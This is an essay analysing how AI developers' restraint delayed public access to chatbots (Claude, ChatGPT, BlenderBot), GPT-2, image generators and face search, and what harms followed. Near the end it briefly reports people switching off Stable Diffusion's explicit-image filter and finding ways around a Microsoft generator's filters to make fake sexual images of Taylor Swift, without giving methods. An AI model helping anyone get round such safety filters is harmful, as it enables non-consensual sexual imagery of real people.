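Besides Google and OpenAI, at least four companies had a chatbot in 2022. Meta and Character.AI opened theirs to the public before ChatGPT launched, while Anthropic and Google's sister company DeepMind withheld theirs. If OpenAI had also withheld its chatbot, the length of the public's wait for something as useful as ChatGPT would have depended on whether Google or any of these four companies was willing to release one first.

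### The chatbots that few people noticed

Meta, which owns Facebook, put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public web page on 5 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT. It had 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a system with internet access and a long-term memory. Meta also released the trained parameters and the code. Only people in the United States could use the demo. They had to be over 18 and accept that the chatbot was for research and entertainment and could make untrue or offensive statements (Meta AI, 2022).

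It soon made both, repeating anti-Semitic stereotypes and seeming unsure whether Joe Biden was president (Hearing, 2022, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*). Meta defended the demo (Meyer, 2022, *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*). Its post *BlenderBot 3* (Meta AI, 2022) argued that chatbots could not become robust without public demos. The post reported 70,000 conversations in the first few days, with users flagging 0.11% of the replies as inappropriate. Like Google, Meta was an incumbent with a reputation to lose, and it released a chatbot anyway. Google's fear of another Tay was a reason to hesitate, but a company of that size could evidently release a chatbot despite such a fear.

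Meta gave up sooner on Galactica, a language model for scientific writing. It put the model online in November 2022 and took it down after three days. Kevin Roose mentioned the withdrawal in a February 2023 New York Times column, which the blog post *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Tony, 2023) reprints in full. Galactica was too specialised to have taken ChatGPT's place.

Character.AI, the chatbot service from De Freitas and Shazeer's company, was a closer substitute. It opened to the public on 16 September 2022, according to Know Your Meme. Anyone who registered could talk to imitations of Albert Einstein, Elon Musk or Sherlock Holmes, or create a new character, and the service logged hundreds of thousands of interactions in its first three weeks (Tiku, 2022, *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*). Its characters later included an English teacher who helped with grammar, according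 to Quartz, so the service was not purely for entertainment. But its launch tweet had only about 380 likes five months later.

The public could chat freely with a large language model by August 2022 at the latest. If that counts as the technology's arrival, Google's restraint, counted from May 2022, delayed it by less than three months, and ChatGPT did not affect the date. This definition is defensible, but it leaves out most of what people wanted from ChatGPT, which could also write essays and code. ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months, according to Roose. The more useful question is when the public would have had a free, general-purpose assistant as good as ChatGPT.

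DeepMind's chatbot, Sparrow, adds little to the answer. DeepMind never opened it to the public and, because it shared a parent company with Google, had the same reputation to protect. DeepMind did publish its rules for Sparrow's behaviour. *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Anthropic later used them as one source for the principles it trains Claude on. DeepMind, like Google, therefore helped a rival with research on a product it was withholding.

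### Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in early 2021. The next year they trained a chatbot, Claude, that was far more powerful than anything their chief executive, Dario Amodei, had seen, and he decided not to release it. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, dates the decision to the summer of 2022, about three months before ChatGPT's release. Anthropic's own *Core views on AI safety* (2023) puts the training of the first version in the spring, which would make the gap closer to six months.

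Anthropic first explained the decision publicly in March 2023, in two sentences of that long post. It said it had prioritized using Claude for safety research over deploying it, and had begun deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. Amodei told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He suspected the decision had been right but called it "not totally clear-cut". He also compared it to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both betray than if neither does.

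He gave a fuller account on a podcast in February 2026, which NDTV reported. Anthropic had worried that releasing Claude would start an arms race and leave too little time to build AI systems safely. After someone else released a chatbot, Anthropic concluded that the race had started and that it could now release Claude. He thought that "probably the world gained a few months" from the wait. He also said that waiting had been "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI by doing so.

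Amodei has an interest in this story, since Anthropic sells itself as the careful AI company. But his motive is easier to believe than Google's was, because Anthropic was an entrant with about 50 employees and no existing product. It had no search advertising and little public reputation to protect. Under the replacement effect, a company like that has a strong incentive to release.

Anthropic may have had practical reasons to wait, though. According to Roose, each ChatGPT conversation cost OpenAI several cents in computing, which probably added up to millions of dollars a week, and the service still broke down frequently. A startup of 50 people might not have been able to run a popular free chatbot in August 2022. Amodei's "few months" therefore looks about right as an upper estimate. If Claude was ready for the public at the end of August, Anthropic's restraint added three months of delay,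 or less if the company would have needed some of that time to prepare.

Google's restraint from May 2022 delayed a public chatbot by up to six and a half months, but the last three of those months also depended on Anthropic holding back. If Anthropic had released Claude at the end of August, Google's restraint would have delayed a public chatbot by about three and a half months.

The commercial cost is harder to estimate than Amodei's remarks suggest. Perrigo thought the decision had likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. By December 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and Claude had tens of millions, according to Kahn. Some of that gap must come from Anthropic's later choice to concentrate on business customers. Amodei defends that choice by arguing that consumer products reward companies for making them addictive. An early release might have won Anthropic the consumer market,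 but a richer company might have taken it away within a year.

Some people suspect that Anthropic eventually released Claude because it needed money. FTX, a cryptocurrency firm that had invested $500 million in Anthropic, went bankrupt in November 2022. In *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, an online discussion of the company's post, a commenter recalled from memory that a limited release of Claude came about two months after the bankruptcy, and that Google invested in Anthropic about a month after that. ChatGPT became a success during the same weeks, so the timing fits Amodei's explanation equally well.

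### Who knew about Claude

Amodei said on the podcast that the decision was public and well documented. It is now, but Anthropic seems to have published nothing about it until March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT's release. People who follow the company closely disagree about what outsiders knew in 2022. In one online argument, a participant passed on an unnamed Anthropic employee's claim that the company's thinking about releases was widely known that year. Another replied that staff had only talked about wanting to consider carefully when to release, and had never presented this as a commitment. Someone else remembered speaking to Amodei in late October 2022 and coming away with the impression that Anthropic would build the best models it could but let others release first. Probably only a small circle of outsiders knew the general approach.

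*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, discusses costly signals, which are promises or actions that show a sender's intentions because the sender would lose something by not following through. The loss can come from breaking a public promise, from money spent at the outset, which some senders can later recover, or from costs that continue into the future. The paper used Claude's delay as an example of continuing costs, since Anthropic gave up future revenue, and argued that the company had made its commitment to safety more credible by waiting until a rival had released something similar. By contrast, it argued, OpenAI's detailed safety document for GPT-4 had made less of an impression because the rush that followed ChatGPT overshadowed it. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

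However, Anthropic's decision to delay could not have reassured most of its rivals in 2022, because they had not heard about it. By the time Anthropic made it public, Google had already announced Bard. The delay worked better as a signal afterwards. Perrigo found that many people in the AI safety community took it as evidence that Anthropic cared more about safety than about money and acclaim. Business customers told Kahn's sources that they preferred Claude partly for its security, so that reputation may since have earned back some of the lost revenue. If so, more of the cost was recoverable than the paper assumed.

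### Why OpenAI launched when it did

OpenAI had spent 2022 on GPT-4, which it planned to release in early 2023 with a few chatbots that would let people try it. In mid-November, executives changed the plan and told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks. According to Roose, who relied on people with knowledge of the company, some executives worried that rivals would upstage them by releasing their own chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. They also thought that feedback on an older model would help improve the new one. Staff updated an unreleased chatbot based on an improved GPT-3, and OpenAI released it as ChatGPT thirteen days after the order. OpenAI declined to comment on Roose's column.

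That reporting is good, but it rests on anonymous sources and does not identify the rivals or explain what OpenAI had heard about them. Readers of AI forums have suggested that the rival was Claude. One commenter believed that Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees and guessed that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because somebody there had seen or heard about a demo, but put the probability of this at only about 30%. It is plausible, since many of Anthropic's staff had worked at OpenAI, the two companies were in the same city, and Amodei has said that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models". But no press report seems to confirm it. OpenAI also had other reasons to worry, because Character.AI was already open to the public and Google had announced that it would let people try LaMDA.

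If Roose's sources are right, fear of a rival brought the launch forward by one to four months, depending on what "early 2023" meant. GPT-4 came out in March. In the delay rule, a rival's hesitation, *h*ᵢ, then depends partly on what it believes the leader is about to do. If a leader holds back without its rivals knowing, they can take their time. If they hear that it has a finished product, they have to guess how long it will wait, and a nervous rival may underestimate this.

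For Anthropic, this would mean that withholding Claude delayed the arrival of a good public chatbot by up to three months, compared with releasing it in August. But building Claude at all may have hastened that arrival, if Claude was what OpenAI feared. Another forum participant made much the same point by ranking a company's options from least to most likely to speed up the field: building nothing, building in complete secrecy, building something that competitors find out about, showing it to the public, and releasing it.

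OpenAI's launch also looks like pre-emption, although Gilbert and Newbery would have expected the incumbent to do this, not the entrant. It seems to have worked, since ChatGPT still had far more users than Claude three years later. This is some evidence against Pichai's view that being first matters little, but customers may have stayed because OpenAI kept improving its product.

### How long the public would have waited

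One view is that without ChatGPT, somebody would have released a similar product within months. OpenAI's own plan for early 2023 strongly supports this view. *Decoding Intentions* notes that OpenAI's customers were already widely using GPT-3.5, the model underlying ChatGPT, when ChatGPT came out. One of those customers could have built a general chatbot on it. To keep such a product from the public, OpenAI would have had to restrict what its customers built as well as what it released itself.

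The March 2023 openings of Claude and Bard add little support for the same view. Both companies released largely in response to ChatGPT, so the dates are poor evidence of what would have happened without it. Google defended its wait until a few weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and Amodei has said that Anthropic felt free to release because another company already had. How long a chatbot release would have taken without ChatGPT therefore depends on which companies would have released without a rival prompting them.

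| What happens if there is no launch in November 2022 | Wait after that date |
|---|---|
| OpenAI keeps to its original plan | 1 to 4 months |
| OpenAI stays out, but Anthropic needs money and releases Claude in March 2023 anyway | 3 to 4 months |
| OpenAI and Anthropic stay out, and Google releases when Pichai guessed it would have | About 9 months |
| All three stay out until Character.AI, Meta or a newcomer has something as good | A year or more |

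If OpenAI had stayed out of the market altogether, it seems most likely that a good public chatbot would have arrived three to nine months after ChatGPT's actual release date. This assumes that Anthropic or Google would have released one unprompted. If each was waiting for the other, the wait could have been much longer. The last row of the table gives the limit, because Character.AI and Meta had shown that they would release without waiting for anybody. Neither had a product as good as ChatGPT, but the people who built LaMDA were working on Character.AI's, and Meta was collecting conversations from the public to improve its own. On the three-to-nine-month estimate, Google's restraint since May 2022 would have delayed a good public chatbot by 9 to 16 months in total. Because OpenAI released ChatGPT, the actual delay was at most six and a half months.

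### Money, talent and the bet on scaling

The opposing view is that a product's release date matters less than the reaction to it. According to Roose, within about two months of ChatGPT's launch, Microsoft had agreed to a $10 billion deal with OpenAI, Baidu was preparing a chatbot in China, and Anthropic was reportedly in talks to raise $300 million. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* includes the judgement that ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment". More money buys more computing power and attracts more researchers, whose results attract more money. On this argument, launching a chatbot three months early could bring later AI systems forward by more than three months.

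Without ChatGPT, a world with several mediocre chatbots might have stayed calm for some time. When ChatGPT was released, BlenderBot 3 had been public for almost four months and Character.AI for two and a half, and neither had set off a comparable response. OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to do so either. Some thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring, and they knew that BlenderBot had flopped.

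Without ChatGPT, the calm would probably have ended when GPT-4 came out. In an online debate about how much ChatGPT sped things up, one participant argued that GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and profitable if nothing had come before it. The companies already in the race had enough money to work at nearly full speed in the months between the two releases, and image generators were attracting investors anyway. ChatGPT also drew governments' attention earlier, which may slow the field down. If investors respond mainly to what AI can do, ChatGPT brought the surge forward by little more than the three and a half months between its release and GPT-4's. If they respond mainly to excitement, which takes time to build, the effect was larger.

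Large investments before ChatGPT favour the first of these possibilities. Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and FTX's $500 million had gone to a startup that had no product on sale. But these sums are much smaller than what followed, and the order of events doesn't show how much of the later money would have been invested without ChatGPT. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* describes the lead in AI changing hands repeatedly by late 2025, with companies matching each other's breakthroughs within months. But they were spending money that the surge had brought in, so their speed doesn't settle the question either.

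A more radical version of this view goes back to OpenAI's bet on scaling, the idea that language models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. Anthropic traces its origins to this work. While at OpenAI, several of its founders made the idea precise in 2019 and then led the effort to train GPT-3. Without that bet, Claude would not have existed in 2022, and Meta might have had no reason to build a chatbot with the same number of parameters as GPT-3. The candidates to replace ChatGPT were therefore less independent of OpenAI than they appear.

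One forum participant thought that without OpenAI, other laboratories could have taken years or even decades to try scaling seriously, because many academics dismissed the idea and unfashionable research can be neglected for a long time. Another answered that by 2023 language models were so promising that the field would lose only a year or two if OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all disappeared. These guesses are compatible, since the first is about the years before GPT-3 and the second is about the years after it.

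Even so, a delay of decades seems too long. Google published the Meena paper months before GPT-3 came out, and the paper's finding about word prediction gave Google's researchers their own reason to build larger models. They might have reached something like LaMDA a year or two later than they did, and Google would then have had even less reason to release it, with no apparent rival. A delay of several years is quite possible on these assumptions, but OpenAI would have had to forgo the research itself, several years before it had a chatbot to withhold.

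## GPT-2 and image generators: copies of withheld models

In February 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT, OpenAI was the cautious company. It described a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version, and within months outsiders were building copies. Much the same happened in 2022 with OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, and with two image generators that Google didn't release. These delays are easier to estimate than the one Google caused by holding back its chatbots, because the copies show when a rival was both able and willing to release.

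### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text. By doing this repeatedly, it could write a page or more that mostly held together, though often only after a few attempts. OpenAI trained the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, on 8 million web pages. On 14 February 2019 the company released a version about a twelfth the size of the full model, which it withheld along with the training data and training code. OpenAI's post *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuse the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive posts on social media, and spam. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the post, made a similar decision about Claude three years later.

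OpenAI did not expect to keep the technology from the public for good, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce its results. It hoped that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It also said it was not sure the decision was right.

In May OpenAI adopted the term staged release and published a version almost three times as large as the first. Two more versions followed.

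| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each model size, what misuse it had seen and how soon others were likely to publish something similar. It judged that many groups could already train a model as good as the one it planned to release, so it had little to gain by waiting.

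OpenAI also gave the larger versions to outside researchers before releasing them to the public. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had found GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had first picked out the better GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would. By November, researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the versions out of ten. The May version scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said that the small increase from the August version to the full model made it more inclined to release the full model.

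Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write white supremacist or jihadist propaganda. OpenAI's program for detecting GPT-2's text caught about 95% of it, which the company considered not enough to rely on. But after nine months OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though it conceded that it could not know of every threat.

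### Rebuilding GPT-2

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated that copying GPT-2 would cost about $50,000. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) also noted that many academics thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity.

Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, announced a full-size copy of GPT-2 in June. He had trained it for about a week on hardware at least as powerful as OpenAI's, following the published paper as closely as he could. The copy was much worse than the original. Its perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 109 on one test and 202 on another, compared with 8.6 and 37 for GPT-2. In *Addendum*, Leahy (2019) attributed this to differences in his training set-up, since he had not known every detail of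 OpenAI's. He thought he could fix the problems easily, but after talking to OpenAI and others he decided not to release the model.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, had better results. They published a full-size copy, OpenGPT-2, on 22 August 2019. OpenAI had not released its training data, but it had said that the data came from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had liked. The students took the links from a public archive of Reddit, extracted the text, and removed near-duplicates and very short documents. They converted the text into the units the model works with using a program that OpenAI had released with its small versions. They took most of their code and training settings from Grover, a similar model whose developers had published its code.

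The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, which matched Howard's estimate, but Google donated it through a programme for researchers. The donation helped two students publish a copy of a rival's language model a few months before Google decided not to release Meena.

Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the copy's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most tests. This is good evidence that the two models predicted text about equally well, though it does not show that people found the copy's writing as convincing. The students argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy, but they had copied it with no experience of language modelling, so a great many other people could too. They also thought that releasing a large model would help defenders, because such models were the best tools for recognising text that similar models had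 written. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI was slowing work on countermeasures more than it was slowing copying (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019).

OpenAI seems to have responded very little. The students tried several times to ask GPT-2's developers about the evaluation and the model, but couldn't reach them. OpenAI then kept to its schedule. In November it said that others had released larger models since August, but that it had continued in order to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

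The students' dataset, OpenWebText, has outlasted their model. In early 2023 it was the most downloaded of 20,000 open datasets on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI tools, with about 1.2 million downloads in February, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Facebook had used it to help train its RoBERTa model. OpenAI then built its detector for GPT-2's writing on RoBERTa, so the dataset helped defenders, as the students had hoped.

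### Grover and the groups that held back

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had described Grover in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (May 2019). It had GPT-2's design but was trained only on news, and its largest version was the same size as GPT-2. It could write an article from a headline. When it rewrote articles from propaganda sites, readers' average rating of their trustworthiness rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. Grover was therefore closer than GPT-2 to the fake news generator that OpenAI feared. It was also the best detector of its own articles, distinguishing them from human-written ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best alternative.

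The team published the code and the smaller versions but gave the largest only to researchers who applied, and more than 30 groups received it. Rowan Zellers, who led the work, explained the decision in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He thought the model was not yet good enough to do much damage, and that a serious propagandist could afford to train a bigger one, since Grover had cost only $35,000. But he was uneasy that his team had set its own rules for access, because the next group with a larger model might choose different ones. On 17 September the team let anyone download the largest version. The team saw little harm in this after others had released large models, according to GitHub's *Grover*.

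Several other groups held back. Hugging Face decided not to release a large model, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, released only a small version of its text generator. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had copied GPT-2, and none had released a full-size version. The number of groups able to build such a model was growing faster than the number willing to release one, but the students' release that month was enough to end the wait.

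### The length and value of the GPT-2 delay

The public got a full-size model from the students a little over six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. OpenAI held its own back for almost nine months, so the last two and a half months didn't delay public access to a model of that size. The students' copy didn't give the public much new capability either, because OpenAI had released the half-size version two days before, and Cornell's readers found that version's text almost as convincing as the full model's.

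OpenAI's example probably lengthened the delay. Zellers wrote that it had partly inspired his team's decision to share the largest Grover only with researchers. If the team had published that version with its paper in May, anyone could have generated fake news with a model of GPT-2's size three and a half months after GPT-2 was announced. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each actor judges independently, but here one company's caution made others more cautious, at least for a few months.

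OpenAI made GPT-2 easier to copy by announcing it. Its paper described the model's design and size and how to collect the data. The missing details hindered Leahy, but the students could take most of them from Grover's code. Zellers' team was cautious with its own largest model, yet it had helped others build one just as large. If OpenAI had kept GPT-2 secret, the delay would probably have been longer, but nobody outside the company could have discussed the risks or studied how to detect such text, which was the purpose of the delay.

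AVID (2023), a database of weaknesses in AI systems, treats the students' copy as proof that a skilled wrongdoer could have done the same before defenders were ready. That seems right, since a cost of $50,000 would not have stopped a government or a large criminal group. It might have stopped the spammers OpenAI also worried about, who profit only if each message costs almost nothing.

The feared flood of fake text did not come in 2019. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert propaganda campaigns that had used its models, and that none had gained much of an audience. Those campaigns used far better models than GPT-2, through a service that OpenAI controlled. Looking back on the GPT-2 decision he had helped to make at OpenAI, Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 375* that the risks people forecast do tend to arrive, but that forecasters have "a poor record" on when, at what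 scale and how badly (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). A six-month delay is of little use against a harm that is years away, unless people use the time to prepare. By 2024 anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20, according to Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*.

Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been very useful for a model as easy to copy as GPT-2, but that it might be useful as a precedent. OpenAI did begin its next well-known release with a small group of users.

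### DALL-E 2, Imagen and Parti

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022. The model produced pictures from a typed description, and they could often pass for photographs or an illustrator's work. OpenAI admitted a small number of people at first and put the rest on a waiting list. It had removed the most explicit images from the training data, and it blocked requests for sexual or violent pictures and for images of public figures. On 20 July it began inviting a million people from the list. It dropped the list on 28 September, when more than 1.5 million people were using the service. It never released the model for download.

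Google was more cautious. It published papers explaining how two image generators worked, Imagen in May 2022 and Parti in June. It released neither the models nor a public demo, because people might misuse them and because the training data, much of it from the web, contained pornography and racist stereotypes. In November Google announced that it would let people try Imagen in AI Test Kitchen, the app in which it had offered its three LaMDA demos, but only to design imaginary cities and dress up cartoon monsters.

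### How Stable Diffusion reached the public

On 22 August 2022 Stability AI, a London startup, released Stable Diffusion, a comparable generator that anyone could download. ActuIA lists the company's partners as the video software company Runway, a research group at LMU Munich, and two volunteer-based organisations, EleutherAI and LAION. About 1,000 researchers had received the model on 10 August, and more than 10,000 people had tested it on a chat server. The restricted stage lasted twelve days, compared with almost nine months for GPT-2.

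OpenGPT-2 was a copy of GPT-2, but Stable Diffusion was built on a method that the Munich group and Runway had developed themselves. Like DALL-E 2 and Imagen, it starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the user's description, until a picture is left. But it does most of this work on a compressed version of the picture and enlarges the result at the end, which takes much less computing. The Munich group and Runway had published this method in December 2021, months before anyone outside OpenAI had heard of DALL-E 2, so they did not need OpenAI's or Google's newest papers to build a rival.

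Stable Diffusion depended on OpenAI's earlier work. In 2021 OpenAI had released CLIP, a model that judges how well a caption fits an image. LAION used CLIP to select more than 5 billion pairs of images and captions from the web, and made the list public. Stability AI and its partners trained Stable Diffusion on parts of that list. The model also uses part of CLIP to interpret the user's description. OpenAI had therefore supplied part of the model that made its own restraint ineffective, much as Google had supplied the transformer for ChatGPT.

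Training Stable Diffusion took 256 Nvidia chips a little over three weeks, or about 150,000 chip-hours. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, put the cost at $600,000 at market prices. That was twelve times the cost of OpenGPT-2 and too much for most students, but a startup with investors could easily afford it. The finished model cost almost nothing to run because, as Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) noted, it worked on most recent home computers.

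How long OpenAI delayed image generation depends on what counts as the technology.

| What the public could do | When | Time since 6 April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Use a good generator without waiting for an invitation | 12 July, when the startup Midjourney opened its service | 3 months |
| Download a good generator and modify it | 22 August, with Stable Diffusion | 4½ months |
| Use DALL-E 2 itself without a waiting list | 28 September | Almost 6 months |

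The three months before Midjourney opened are probably the best estimate of the delay for ordinary users. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to add computers, rather than holding back out of caution, since it had to run every request on its own machines. From late May the delay also depended on Google, which could have released Imagen about seven weeks before Midjourney opened.

OpenAI dropped its waiting list five weeks after Stable Diffusion came out. The timing suggests that competition sped up the decision, and OpenAI had less reason to keep people waiting once they could get a similar model elsewhere. But it had already invited a million people in July, so it might well have opened to everyone that autumn anyway.

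OpenAI planned from early on to release GPT-2 in full, and the students only released their copy sooner. But neither OpenAI nor Google showed any sign of planning to release a downloadable image generator, so without Stability AI the public would have had to wait for some other group to do it. The wait might have been short, since Kakao Brain, a South Korean company, released an open model based on DALL-E 2's published design in December 2022. If it would have done so without Stable Diffusion's example, Stability AI brought open image generators forward by less than four months.

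### Fake pictures and sexual images

According to Willison's *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), the crucial difference between Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 was that people could have their own copy of Stable Diffusion. This mattered for safety because anyone running the model at home could switch off its filter for explicit pictures. The licence forbade harmful uses, but that would deter only people who cared about following it. Days before the public release, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported concern that the model would produce fake images of public figures because it lacked DALL-E 2's restrictions.

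Such fakes did appear, though not only from open models. The best-known early example, a picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat, fooled many people in March 2023. It came from Midjourney, which ran its generator as a closed service.

Sexual images have done more documented harm. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, reported that users of one hidden forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged almost 3,000 to be criminal under British law. The makers could legally download everything they needed and work offline, where no company's filter could stop them. Two months later, researchers at Stanford University found more than 3,000 suspected images of child abuse in LAION's list, and LAION took the list down.

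Adults, mostly women, have also been victims. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that turned ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes without their consent. The sites had received 200 million visits in six months. Such abuse began before Stable Diffusion. People had been putting women's faces into pornographic videos since 2017, but that took more effort and usually required many pictures of the victim.

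Closed services did not entirely prevent fake sexual images. In January 2024, such images of the singer Taylor Swift reached tens of millions of viewers. The technology site 404 Media traced them to a group whose members had used a Microsoft image generator and found ways around its filters. Microsoft could then close the gaps for every user at once. Stability AI could not do this after it released Stable Diffusion in August 2022. It trained a second version that November on data with far fewer explicit images, but many users complained and kept using the first.

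By then Stability AI had also seen that its own caution could achieve little. In October 2022 it said it was taking more time over version 1.5, partly to keep people from using the model illegally. Runway, which had helped develop the model and had its own claim to it, published it the same month. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down, then withdrew the request.

OpenAI's restraint with GPT-2 delayed a harm that was still years away. Serious harm from image generators came soon after the release, and the leaders' restraint had postponed it by only a few months. The filters on DALL-E 2 probably did more good than its waiting list, because they kept restraining OpenAI's own users after the list was gone. Leading developers now usually test a new model with selected users and then sell access to it online without releasing its parameters, while open-weight models follow some months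 behind.

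## Face search: Google, Facebook and Clearview AI

The public waited years for face search, compared with only months for a good image generator. A user uploads a picture of someone's face, and the search engine returns other pictures of that person from the web, with links to the pages where they appear. Those pages often give the person's name, and sometimes an employer, friends or a home address. Google said in 2011 that it had built such a system and would not release it. Most Americans did not learn that such a tool was on sale until January 2020, when The New York Times exposed a startup called Clearview AI.

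Face-search software converts each face into a list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures of the same person, and then looks for the closest matches among the faces it has stored. The more faces it searches, the more likely it is to produce a false match. Suppose it confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons. A search among a user's 500 friends then produces a false match about once in 2,000 searches, while a search among 100 million people produces about 100 false matches. A program that recognises a user's friends is therefore much easier to build than one that recognises anybody. The evidence about Google and Facebook covers both kinds.

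### What Google and Facebook had

Google bought Neven Vision, a face recognition company, in 2006 and used its technology to help people label friends and family in the photo library Picasa. By 2010 Google was delaying more ambitious uses. Critics had just attacked the company over Buzz, a social network that revealed whom its users emailed most. Eric Schmidt, then chief executive, promised that any face recognition product would be "highly, highly planned, discussed and reviewed", according to ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms*.

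In March 2011, Hartmut Neven, who had joined Google with his company, told CNN that Google could link names to the public photographs on Facebook, Flickr and similar sites (*Google making app that would identify people's faces*, 2011). "That we could do today," he said. Such projects had often stalled inside Google over how privacy advocates would react, and he added that an established company had to be "way more conservative than a little startup that has nothing to lose". Eleven years later, Jeff Dean gave staff much the same reason for withholding LaMDA.

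CNN also reported that Google was working on an app that would identify people who had consented. Google said the report was wrong. CNN replied that it had a recording and that a Google press officer had sat through the interview, according to Ubergizmo's *Google facial recognition app* (2011). The dispute was more about Google's plans than its abilities. Search Engine Land's *With mobile face recognition, Google crosses the creepy line* retracted its story about the app after speaking to Google, but still said the company had been capable of this for several years.

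At a conference on 31 May, Schmidt, by then executive chairman, said, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it." Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* quoted the remark. As far as he knew, Google had never built and then withheld any other technology. He feared that someone might merge it with surveillance databases and use it for oppression, according to Energy Daily's *Google's Schmidt insists it's no one-trick pony*. Spak's *Google* (2011) reported that earlier in May he had called a database of faces "crossing the creepy line" and predicted that some company would cross it.

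By 2015 or 2016, Facebook employees had a phone app that named the people they pointed it at. Facebook confirmed this in VentureBeat's *Facebook confirms facial recognition app, says it was only for internal use* (2019), but said the app could recognise only employees and those of their friends who had switched on face recognition, which is easier than recognising anyone at all. In Fresh Air's *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology*, Kashmir Hill, the New York Times reporter who exposed Clearview, described a more striking example she later found for her book *Your Face Belongs to Us* (2023). In a video from a Facebook conference room, an engineer wore a smartphone on the brim of a baseball cap, and the phone called out the name of whoever he looked at.

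The people in the room were presumably colleagues, so the video doesn't prove that Facebook could name a stranger in the street. But few organisations had more photographs labelled with names, and Facebook could have tried. In 2021 Andrew Bosworth, a senior executive, told staff that software that could name someone at a dinner party was "hugely controversial" and needed a public debate first, according to IAPP's *Facebook, Google have unreleased biometrics capabilities*.

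### How Clearview built its version

Hoan Ton-That, who built Clearview's software, had no background in face recognition. His best-known products were an obscure iPhone game and an app that put Donald Trump's hair on people's photos, according to Techdirt's *Law Enforcement's New Facial Recognition Toy Scrapes Photos From Websites* (2020). In 2016 he met Richard Schwartz, a former adviser to New York mayor Rudy Giuliani, and they founded Smartcheckr, which later became Clearview. Ton-That read academic papers on image recognition and drew on face recognition algorithms that programmers had shared online.

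Ton-That got photographs by scraping, or automatically copying them from websites. One early source was Venmo, a payment service whose home page showed real transactions as they happened, with the users' profile pictures. Hill said on a podcast by the digital rights group EFF that Ton-That's program visited the page every few seconds and collected millions of faces. He then scraped Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube. Clearview had 3 billion pictures of faces by January 2020 and 30 billion by 2023, many of them of the same people.

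Clearview's founders had a working version of the app by January 2017, when they used it to look for left-wing infiltrators among people buying tickets to a party celebrating Trump's inauguration. They then offered it to Hungary's government for border control, saying they had tuned it to recognise people connected with George Soros, the billionaire who funds liberal causes. They also pitched it to hotels and grocery chains and gave it to potential investors. John Catsimatidis, who owns a chain of New York grocery stores, used it to find out who his daughter was having dinner with.

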